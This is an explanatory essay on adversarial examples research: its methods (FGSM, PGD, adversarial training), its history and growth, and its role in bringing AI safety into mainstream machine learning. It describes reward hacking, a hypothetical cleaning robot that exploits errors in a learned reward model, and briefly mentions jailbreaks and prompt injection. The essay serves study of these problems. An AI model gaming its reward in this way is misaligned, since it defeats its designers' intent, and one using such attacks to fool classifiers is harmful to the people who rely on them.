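# Adversarial Examples Research as a Precedent and a Warning for Bringing AI Safety into Mainstream Machine Learning

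## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. The best-known kind is a photograph with a faint pattern added. A person sees no difference, but an image classifier that had recognized a pig now outputs "airliner". Research took off after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that such images could be produced for every network it studied. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on the subject, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. An automated continuation at Waseda had added another 2,806 by September 2026.

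That makes adversarial examples probably the clearest case of a safety problem that ordinary machine learning researchers took up in large numbers, and so a good case for studying what happens when the mainstream adopts such a problem. More attention does not guarantee more progress. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) argues that poorly chosen research objectives held this field back for a decade, and that later tests showed most of its proposed defenses to be flawed. Understanding the dispute requires only a few technical ideas, which are simpler than the size of the literature suggests.

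### Broad and narrow definitions

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses. In the narrow sense, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, it is an input that the model handled correctly until a very small change made the model get it wrong. In the broad sense, it is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if it didn't begin as an ordinary image or a person would notice something odd. Goodfellow, who coined the term, prefers the broad sense in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). One of his examples is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model of the time tagged only as "material". The photograph counts because he was looking for a scene that would fool the model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopt the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), because they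 think what matters is who supplied the input and why.

Under Goodfellow's definition, an input can be an adversarial example even if it fails to fool the model. If only successful attempts counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, so it couldn't be used to measure robustness.

Most of the measuring, though, has used the narrow sense, because it translates directly into an optimization problem.

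### The attacker's problem

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the starting input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The perturbation $\delta$ lists the amount that the attacker adds to each value. The loss $L$, which training is designed to reduce, is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the perturbation under one of a family of distance measures, the ℓp norms, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest size the attacker may use. With $p=\infty$ the size is the largest change to any single value, and with $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓp ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

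The most popular test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. The usual limit on an attack is $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8.

The tool for solving this problem is already part of training a network. Developers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes this for all the weights in one backward pass through the network, and training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the pixels, so continuing the same pass back to the input gives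 a gradient for every pixel. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in a set of MIT lecture notes titled *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe training as minimizing the loss over the weights, and an attack as holding the weights constant and maximizing the loss over the input.

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

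$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component. Every pixel value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up where an increase would raise the loss and down where a decrease would. An ℓ∞ limit caps each pixel's change separately, so changing one pixel by less doesn't let the attacker change another by more. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people still read the digits easily. A maxout network, a strong design at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

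### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model. For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 could multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results, with a score above zero meaning "cat" and a score below zero meaning "not cat". Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, which gives 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Suppose some weights are positive and some negative, with an average absolute value of 0.1.

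An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon=8/255$, or about 0.031, looks at the sign of each weight. To raise the score, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. Each change contributes only about 0.003 to the score, but all of them push the same way:

$$3072\times\frac{8}{255}\times 0.1\approx 9.6$$

Now let a coin flip decide the direction for each pixel. The changes are exactly as large as before, but their effects on the score have random signs and mostly cancel. The average shift is zero. The typical shift (the standard deviation, if all the weights have size 0.1) grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

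$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\times 0.1\approx 0.17$$

So the noise would barely change an image's score of +5, while an attacker who reverses the signs could lower it to −4.6. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072, and this factor grows with resolution. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, it would be nearly 400.

Real classifiers also tolerate random noise much better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero for both a linear classifier and a small neural network.

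The linear account explains how changes too small to see can flip a model's answer, and why shallow, older kinds of classifiers are vulnerable too. It also explains why training on noisy images helps so little. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on digits with random noise of size $\varepsilon$ in every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial ones. The account also suggests why an adversarial example that fools one model often fools another, since two linear models trained on different samples of the same data tend to learn similar weights.

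But a deep network is not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. This refutes the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but a looser version may still hold, because many pieces with similar slopes would add up to something close to a straight line, and the sign method does work. The linear account also explains little about why training settles on weights that an attacker can exploit. There was still no agreed explanation when Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that the cause may be that networks pack more concepts into their internal representations than there are dimensions to hold them,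 so the concepts interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports evidence that such packing is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also become vulnerable in other ways.

### Iterated attacks and adversarial training

Since the slope changes as the input moves, a gradient taken at the starting image is a poor guide to the far side of the ball. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. The version now in general use is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

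$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball and takes a sign step of small size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. The attacker repeats the step and projection, often ten or more times. Kurakin and colleagues compared their iterated attack with the one-step method on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The one-step method halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and then did little further damage until the budget passed 32. The iterated attack fooled the classifier more often, and with finer changes.

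There is no proof that PGD comes close to the worst point in the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

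The same paper gave the standard defense its usual form. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on typical inputs, and nothing in that objective rewards a model for withstanding an adversary. Adversarial training changes the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem again, and the outer minimization is training. In practice the developer draws a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels, and repeats with a new batch. Each round needs new attacks because the update has changed the model. A theorem about min-max problems justifies taking the training gradient at the worst point found. Deep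 networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, as the MIT notes acknowledge, but the procedure still works fairly well.

Adversarial training with the ten attack steps common on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much compute per iteration as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The gains depend on the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method in training and cut their network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

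### Threat models and robust accuracy

Figures like these can't be interpreted without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can swap the image for a different one. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack).

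In the standard setup, which most papers use, the attacker gets a random test input and may change it only within an ℓp ball. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" and defends it as convenient. Inside a small enough ball the right answer should stay the same, so researchers can copy the label from the original image and score any number of attacked images without having a person check them. On this view, the perturbation is kept small to preserve the label, not to hide the attack. Whether real attackers face any such limit is contentious in the literature.

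Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. This deliberately favors the attacker. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public, and a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, though the reverse does not hold. White-box rules also make the defender move first. Goodfellow regards this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved, since a defender who sees the attack in advance can usually just train on it.

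Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. It measures performance on the worst permitted version of each input, whereas ordinary or "clean" accuracy measures average performance. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate an average, but finding the true worst case inside the ball is computationally intractable for most networks of practical size. Any robust accuracy obtained by attack is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. To make results comparable, most researchers now run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and post their scores on a public leaderboard, RobustBench.

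On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$, robust accuracy has risen slowly from 46% in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, using 300 million synthetic training images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reached 74.97% with a different type of network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's most robust model at 75.28%. That model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still gave the state of the art as 74%.

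A perfect score is probably out of reach under these rules. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In their small study, people also leveled off near there, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their labeled class. They estimate that getting a network to that level by scale alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model needed.

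Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the worry about it concerns rare but severe failures, which good average performance does not rule out. Ordinary testing is poor at finding such failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion. Someone who searches for the failure deliberately, as an attacker would, has a better chance of finding it.

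## How a 2013 finding became a large research field

Security researchers were fooling machine learning models, starting with spam filters, long before anyone tried it on deep networks. A simple statistical filter gave each word a weight, high for words typical of spam and low for words typical of ordinary mail, and blocked any message whose total was too high. Spammers responded by misspelling high-weight words and adding low-weight ones. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed nobody was manipulating the data, so a filter could get much worse soon after release. They modeled filtering as a game and built a filter that was optimal against the spammer's best strategy. In their experiments, it did far better than an ordinary filter.

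Dalvi assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and worked out how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to beat it. The same year, they also studied the padding trick in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They found that adding random or common words had no effect on one popular kind of filter, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), so the spammer had to know which words mattered.

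*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject by two researchers who took part in it, describes how attackers then learned to change the words with the largest weights first. Defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words. This reasoning is close to the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for images about ten years later, including the point that random changes fail. By 2007 the subject had a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so machine learning researchers could have known about it.

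Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear version. They suspected that the model's internal transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall reading this and wondering what would happen if someone designed the attack specifically for a nonlinear model. Šrndić and Laskov then co-authored the paper that showed their guess was wrong.

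In that paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{x}\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the attacker's original file, and $g(x)$ is the classifier's score, with a positive score meaning "malicious". The distance $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the file. The 2013 paper solved this problem with what was essentially projected gradient descent, four years before Mądry and colleagues made that the standard attack on image classifiers.

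The main test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, classified by their counts of structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing an object tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The attack worked almost as well without direct access to the model. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 files, labeled with the target's outputs, and built attacks against the substitute to use on the target. Neural networks held up better at first, but only because their scores were so flat in places that the gradient couldn't guide the attack. Adding a term that pulled the file toward typical legitimate files let the attack proceed.

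The paper also included a small experiment on MNIST that caused a linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7. Biggio and colleagues called this a "toy example" and described the malware test as the realistic one. Most later research used images.

### The deep learning discovery

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, who cite a talk by Ian Goodfellow, the team wanted to see what a network had learned about the objects it recognized, not to study attackers. They altered images until the network classified them differently. They expected to see some meaningful change in the background or in the object's shape, but the changes were almost imperceptible.

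Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage. Szegedy and colleagues did the reverse. They chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\|+L(x+\delta,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m$$

The constraint keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within the legal range. The constant $c$ sets the penalty for a larger perturbation, and the team searched over values of $c$ to find a small perturbation that still worked. The method required a lot of computation because each value of $c$ required a run of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm.

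They tried it on linear classifiers and small networks for MNIST, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion parameters that others had trained on YouTube images. AlexNet was the ImageNet classifier that had helped set off the deep learning boom a year earlier. They succeeded on every image they tried. One figure shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. After changes that are very hard to see, AlexNet labeled every one "ostrich".

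The same adversarial examples often fooled other networks too, which was more puzzling because training starts from random weights and ends somewhere different each time, so each network should make its own mistakes. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each, and built adversarial examples against the first network. With the smallest perturbations that always fooled the first network, the second misclassified only 5.9% of the examples, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. With larger perturbations, at a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A network of a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98%. So the flaw couldn't be just an accident of one network's weights or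 one sample of data.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes two properties of how networks represent what they learn. One is that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The other is that a network can do well on new images and still fail on slightly altered versions of nearly all of them. Szegedy and colleagues treated this second property as a puzzle about generalization. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare yet lie close to almost every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such examples occur. They also got a small network's error on ordinary digits below 1.2% by mixing adversarial examples into its training, including ones built for its inner layers. With a standard penalty on large weights alone, the error was 1.6%.

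Some readers have kept that first interpretation. In the reading notes *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls adversarial examples the most interesting thing to come out of deep learning. Shalizi values them less as security holes than as "windows on to what the networks are doing".

A year after the discovery, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method, which replaced the L-BFGS search with a single gradient calculation. Szegedy's team had not been able to experiment much with training on adversarial examples, because each one needed its own slow search. The new method was fast enough to generate fresh examples throughout training. Training on them made the network more resistant to attack and reduced its error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.78%, about level with the best published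 result for that version of the task. Researchers with no interest in security therefore had a reason to try the technique. Goodfellow and colleagues also described the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it" and cited two groups that had already begun designing more resistant models.

### Separate from the earlier security work

The deep learning research began with almost no contact with the older field. Szegedy and colleagues cite 13 works, none from the security literature. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014, and they list techniques that the newcomers rediscovered, including the iterated gradient attack and the use of a substitute model to craft attacks when the real model's gradients are hidden.

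Biggio and Roli had a stake in this, since some of the overlooked work was their own, but Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known newcomers, agrees with them. He and David Wagner wrote an influential 2016 paper on attacking neural networks. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) admits that the paper gives the impression that the field began in 2014. He had read none of the earlier papers and doubts that reading them would have changed much, because the problems differed enough to need new approaches. But he also says that earlier work on support vector machines and decision trees did "very similar things", so he may be underrating what he missed. The separation didn't last, and Carlini (2018) listed the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues as preliminary reading in a guide for newcomers.

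The two groups also had different purposes in mind for adversarial examples. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that would flip a network's answer, which is a sensible way to measure the network's sensitivity. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples in general should be minimal. An attacker who can make a larger change will do so to make the model confidently wrong. Deep learning researchers kept the convention of small perturbations, which came from a study of how networks generalize.

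### Counting the papers

By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples from the previous two years on arXiv, where most machine learning papers first appear. The 2017 meeting of ICLR, one of the main deep learning conferences, already included papers on attacks that still worked after the images were printed and photographed, attacks on game-playing agents, and several detection methods. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) judged that attacks were still ahead but that "the defense side is starting to catch up".

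Carlini's list had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019. It then grew by roughly 180 papers a month until it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's continuation has grown by about 240 a month, and the two lists together held 16,503 papers by September 1, 2026.

These totals depend on which papers the compilers include. Carlini called his list "unfiltered". *Adversarial Examples (Related Work)* describes a similar list by Lorenz, which includes any paper that focuses on adversarial examples or uses them extensively. Lorenz has tracked the papers personally for several years and can't guarantee that the list is complete.

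The Waseda group continues the list automatically, using a simple text classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier gives weight to words that are frequent in a paper but rare elsewhere, and estimates the probability that the paper belongs on the list. In tests on unseen papers, a paper from Carlini's list outscored one from outside it 99.8% of the time. The page shows every paper that scores 40% or more, so it includes some with an estimated probability below one half. A few entries look like mistakes. One, which scored 73%, is about using machine learning to detect a common attack on websites, and nothing in its title suggests an attack on the model itself.

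More importantly, many recent entries have little to do with altered images. The August 2026 papers include studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Others concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit the broad definition of an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model go wrong, but poisoning doesn't, because it tampers with the training instead. Since the classifier learned from Carlini's entries, his list probably contained a similar mixture. The figure of 16,503 is therefore best read as a rough count of papers on attacking and defending machine learning models. Fewer of them study small changes to images, and neither list gives that number.

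### Why this problem spread

The papers and their dates are well documented, but the evidence for why the field grew is limited mainly to participants' recollections and comparisons with lines of research that did not grow.

The most useful comparison is with a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues, which had nearly everything that people now credit for the field's success. It had an exact objective, a gradient attack that worked on several kinds of models, experiments on MNIST, and a single measure of the damage, the share of malicious files that got through when the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones. It came out in the same year as the paper by Szegedy and colleagues but did not set off a comparable boom, so a clear objective can't have been enough.

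Biggio and colleagues' paper lacked a striking demonstration. In the version of their digit attack that imitated real examples of the target class, the altered 3 looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, so the classifier's mistake was not very surprising. The error in the AlexNet figure is absurd even to a reader with no training in security. AlexNet was also the kind of model that excited machine learning researchers, while Biggio and colleagues mostly attacked older classifiers. Szegedy's co-authors worked at Google, Facebook and two universities prominent in deep learning, which surely helped their paper get attention. We can't tell from a single pair of papers how much each difference mattered.

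Carlini attributes most of the success of his 2016 paper to lucky timing. He writes that researchers knew so little about the problem that there were "lots of easy ideas to write down", but enough that the papers were no longer confused. Deep learning had just become fashionable, which made the work exciting even where it resembled older research. But when he and Wagner first submitted the paper, to a European security conference, one reviewer told them that it was not a computer security paper and should go to a machine learning venue. By 2022, he writes, the paper was the sixth most cited ever to appear at a computer security conference.

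Carlini also describes how the objective became standard. Some early papers never defined how close an adversarial example had to be to the original, and others used odd distance measures of their own. Few compared their methods with earlier ones, partly because there weren't many. His paper offered attacks for all the common ℓp norms, and he thinks this helped make those norms the usual choice. Once researchers agreed on a norm, a dataset and a value of epsilon, they could compare defenses by a single number, robust accuracy. It is plausible, though an inference, that this drew people in, because newcomers and busy reviewers could tell what counted as an improvement.

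The experiments were also easy to run. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are free and small, and a one-step attack needs only one gradient calculation per image. Images were easier to work with than older security problems such as malware detection. To fool a malware detector, an attacker has to change a file's features without breaking the malware, and Biggio and colleagues warned that some features are very hard to translate back into a real file. An image's features are its pixels, so the attacker can change them directly and save the result. A student with one graphics card could do publishable work on images, which was hardly true of malware.

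Attacks and defenses also prompted more papers, since every published defense gave attackers a new target and every successful attack gave defenders a reason to propose something else. Both kinds of papers could do well. The attack paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won a best paper award in 2018 at ICML, another leading conference (Carlini, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*). Carlini estimated in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) that each of the three main machine learning conferences was by then receiving 50 to 100 new defenses per meeting. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recent defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

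Carlini attributes the cycle to incentives. Someone who has spent six months on a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that no conference would accept. If another group breaks the defense after publication, that group gets a paper too. A weak defense then produces two papers, when more careful testing by its author would have produced none.

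## The case for adversarial examples as a model for mainstreaming safety

In the mid-2010s, many AI researchers did not want to discuss catastrophic risks. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Conn (2016) recalls in *Transcript* that researchers kept insisting that the talks cover only short-term issues. Yet machine learning researchers were by then writing papers about adversarial examples, a type of failure that also concerned people worried about advanced AI.

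A researcher who rejects talk of catastrophe can still run an attack and reproduce the classifier's failure. The failure shows that a model can perform very well on average and terribly in the worst case, and many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on the same point. On the favorable reading of this history, safety researchers can bring a concern into the mainstream by stating it as a technical problem, without first winning an argument about the future.

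OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) comes close to making this case. Ian Goodfellow and five co-authors called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on right away. They acknowledged that AI safety usually brings to mind a much harder problem, how to make systems far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended. Nobody could experiment on such systems in 2017, but simple algorithms were already behaving in unintended ways. One game-playing agent, for example, moved its Pong paddle down when it should have gone up. The post ends by inviting machine learning researchers to help "close this gap between what designers intend and how algorithms behave". That goal is close to a definition of alignment, though the post doesn't rely on any claims about superintelligence.

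### Why the failure was persuasive

Most machine learning research had assumed that training and test examples come independently from the same source. Under that assumption, the error rate on the test set is a good forecast of the error rate in use. Goodfellow explained in his 2018 lecture that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The attacker can choose unusual inputs, which don't come from the same source, and can send a successful one repeatedly, so the inputs aren't independent. Even if a classifier gets only 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker who finds one of those inputs can make it fail every time by resubmitting it.

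Goodfellow also explains why researchers didn't take an interest sooner. Before about 2013, models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that another one wasn't surprising. Then they began to match people on several benchmarks, and an error on a nearly unchanged photograph became surprising. He compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. This history suggests that the precedent is limited, because demonstrating a failure may persuade people only once the system is good enough for them to expect success.

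The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives two reasons to care that a classifier fails on images constructed to fool it. The practical reason is that many applications have to handle inputs from people who can't be trusted. The other is that the failures reveal how poorly we understand the systems we are building. The second reason is the one that matters for the safety case, and it holds even if nobody ever attacks an image classifier.

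### Adversarial examples in the safety agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, tried to restate AI safety in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. It discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behavior by badly designed systems, and its running example was an office-cleaning robot. It argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

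Adversarial examples appear in the paper under reward hacking, one of its five problems, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Nobody can write a formula for "clean", so a designer might train a neural network to judge how clean the office is and reward the robot for a high score. The network may then have errors like those Szegedy and colleagues found, and the robot would be rewarded for finding them.

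Let $R(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$ and $\hat R(a)$ the network's estimate of it. The robot picks the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,\hat R(a)$$

Like an attacker, the robot searches for an input that drives a learned function to an extreme output. Suppose it has a million possible actions, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The network's estimate is within 0.05 of the truth for all but ten of them, and it gives those ten a score of 5. An inspector who tried actions at random would need about 100,000 tries, on average, to find one of the ten. A robot that searches well for the highest score picks one of them every time, so its own search finds the errors without an attacker.

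This is the most direct link between adversarial examples and alignment, but the two cases differ in important ways. An attacker tries to cause an error, while the robot optimizes for a high score, which it may earn by doing the task well. The robot also isn't confined to an ℓp ball and may choose any action it can carry out. Amodei and colleagues listed adversarial training as one of ten possible remedies for reward hacking and warned that it could address only a subset of cases. They treated attacks by malicious outsiders as a security problem, a related topic that their paper did not cover.

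DeepMind's researchers gave the problem a more prominent place. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated environments for testing agents, includes "robustness to adversaries" in its list of safety problems and cites Szegedy and colleagues. In September 2018, the company started a safety research blog. According to Vika's *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), the first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means giving a system the right objective, robustness means keeping it within safe limits whatever the conditions, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in use. Analytics India Magazine reported that robustness covered adversarial inputs, unsafe exploration, and shifts between training and deployment conditions.

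In 2016, adversarial examples illustrated what could go wrong with a learned objective. By 2018, they were mainly used to show how a system with the right objective could still fail under hostile conditions. The new category suited existing research, since a paper on ℓp attacks counts as robustness work without mentioning rewards or agents. But the change also made it easier to lose sight of the robot that exploits its own objective.

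DeepMind (2019) later treated adversarial robustness as a relatively well-studied case whose lessons researchers could apply to other requirements. The main lesson was to test models against strong attacks. The company wanted researchers to search for violations of many kinds of specification, train models to satisfy them and, where possible, prove that a model satisfies them on every input. In an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours compared the attitude behind this approach to that of bridge builders, who don't leave the job of keeping the bridge standing to a few specialists, because that job is central to the whole project.

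The scheme also reached policy readers through CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which adopted the same three categories in its series "Key Concepts in AI Safety". The brief on robustness introduced adversarial examples as "a particularly challenging type of input" and described a safety approach to preventing the failures they cause.

### Writing for readers who reject the larger worry

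*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave adversarial robustness its own section. Its agenda had four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the wider systems in which people use models. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The paper defined its subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

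They also wanted the field to change direction. They wrote that simplified problems help drive progress, but that researchers may have focused too heavily on small ℓp perturbations. A malicious program only has to get past the detector, and doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless one. Someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate an image as well as alter its pixels.

The paper says little about human extinction, deliberately so according to Dan Hendrycks. In a comment published in the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that it avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate readers. He called research devoted exclusively to AGI "a nonstarter" for most academics. The paper either leaves existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential) implicit or refers to them as "permanent catastrophe".

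Hendrycks repeated the point in a later post for readers who already took existential risk seriously. Much of the academic audience, according to the post, "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". For its new readers, the post describes adversarial robustness differently: one future AI system might score outcomes according to human values while another tries to maximize the score, and a more robust scorer would be harder to game. This is the cleaning robot's problem from 2016 on a larger scale. The post also lists "safety community building" among the benefits of robustness research, so winning people over was an explicit part of the case for it.

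The post rates the topic highest for importance but lowest for neglectedness, because so many researchers already worked on it. One paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on detecting anomalous inputs had only somewhat more than 1,000. Hendrycks also liked that methods for making vision models robust rarely make them more capable, so the research does not speed up the technology it is meant to make safer. In 2014, the research had been attractive for the opposite reason, because training on adversarial examples had reduced the error on ordinary digits. By 2018, according to Goodfellow, the strongest defenses usually made ordinary accuracy worse. The field kept growing anyway, so researchers must have had other reasons to stay.

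Hendrycks's account is good evidence of what the authors intended. It is weaker evidence that the strategy worked, because nobody also published a version that discussed extinction openly to see whether academics received it differently.

### The 2021 grants

Open Philanthropy, a large funder that counts advanced AI among its main concerns, funded this research in 2021. It recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Mądry's work at MIT and $330,000 for David Wagner at Berkeley. Good Ventures, its partner foundation, records another $330,000 for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Open Philanthropy also recommended an early-career grant of $330,792 to Stanford for Dimitris Tsipras, a co-author of Mądry's 2017 paper on adversarial training, and its *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* announces another of $265,000 for Cihang Xie. The five grants total about $2.7 million.

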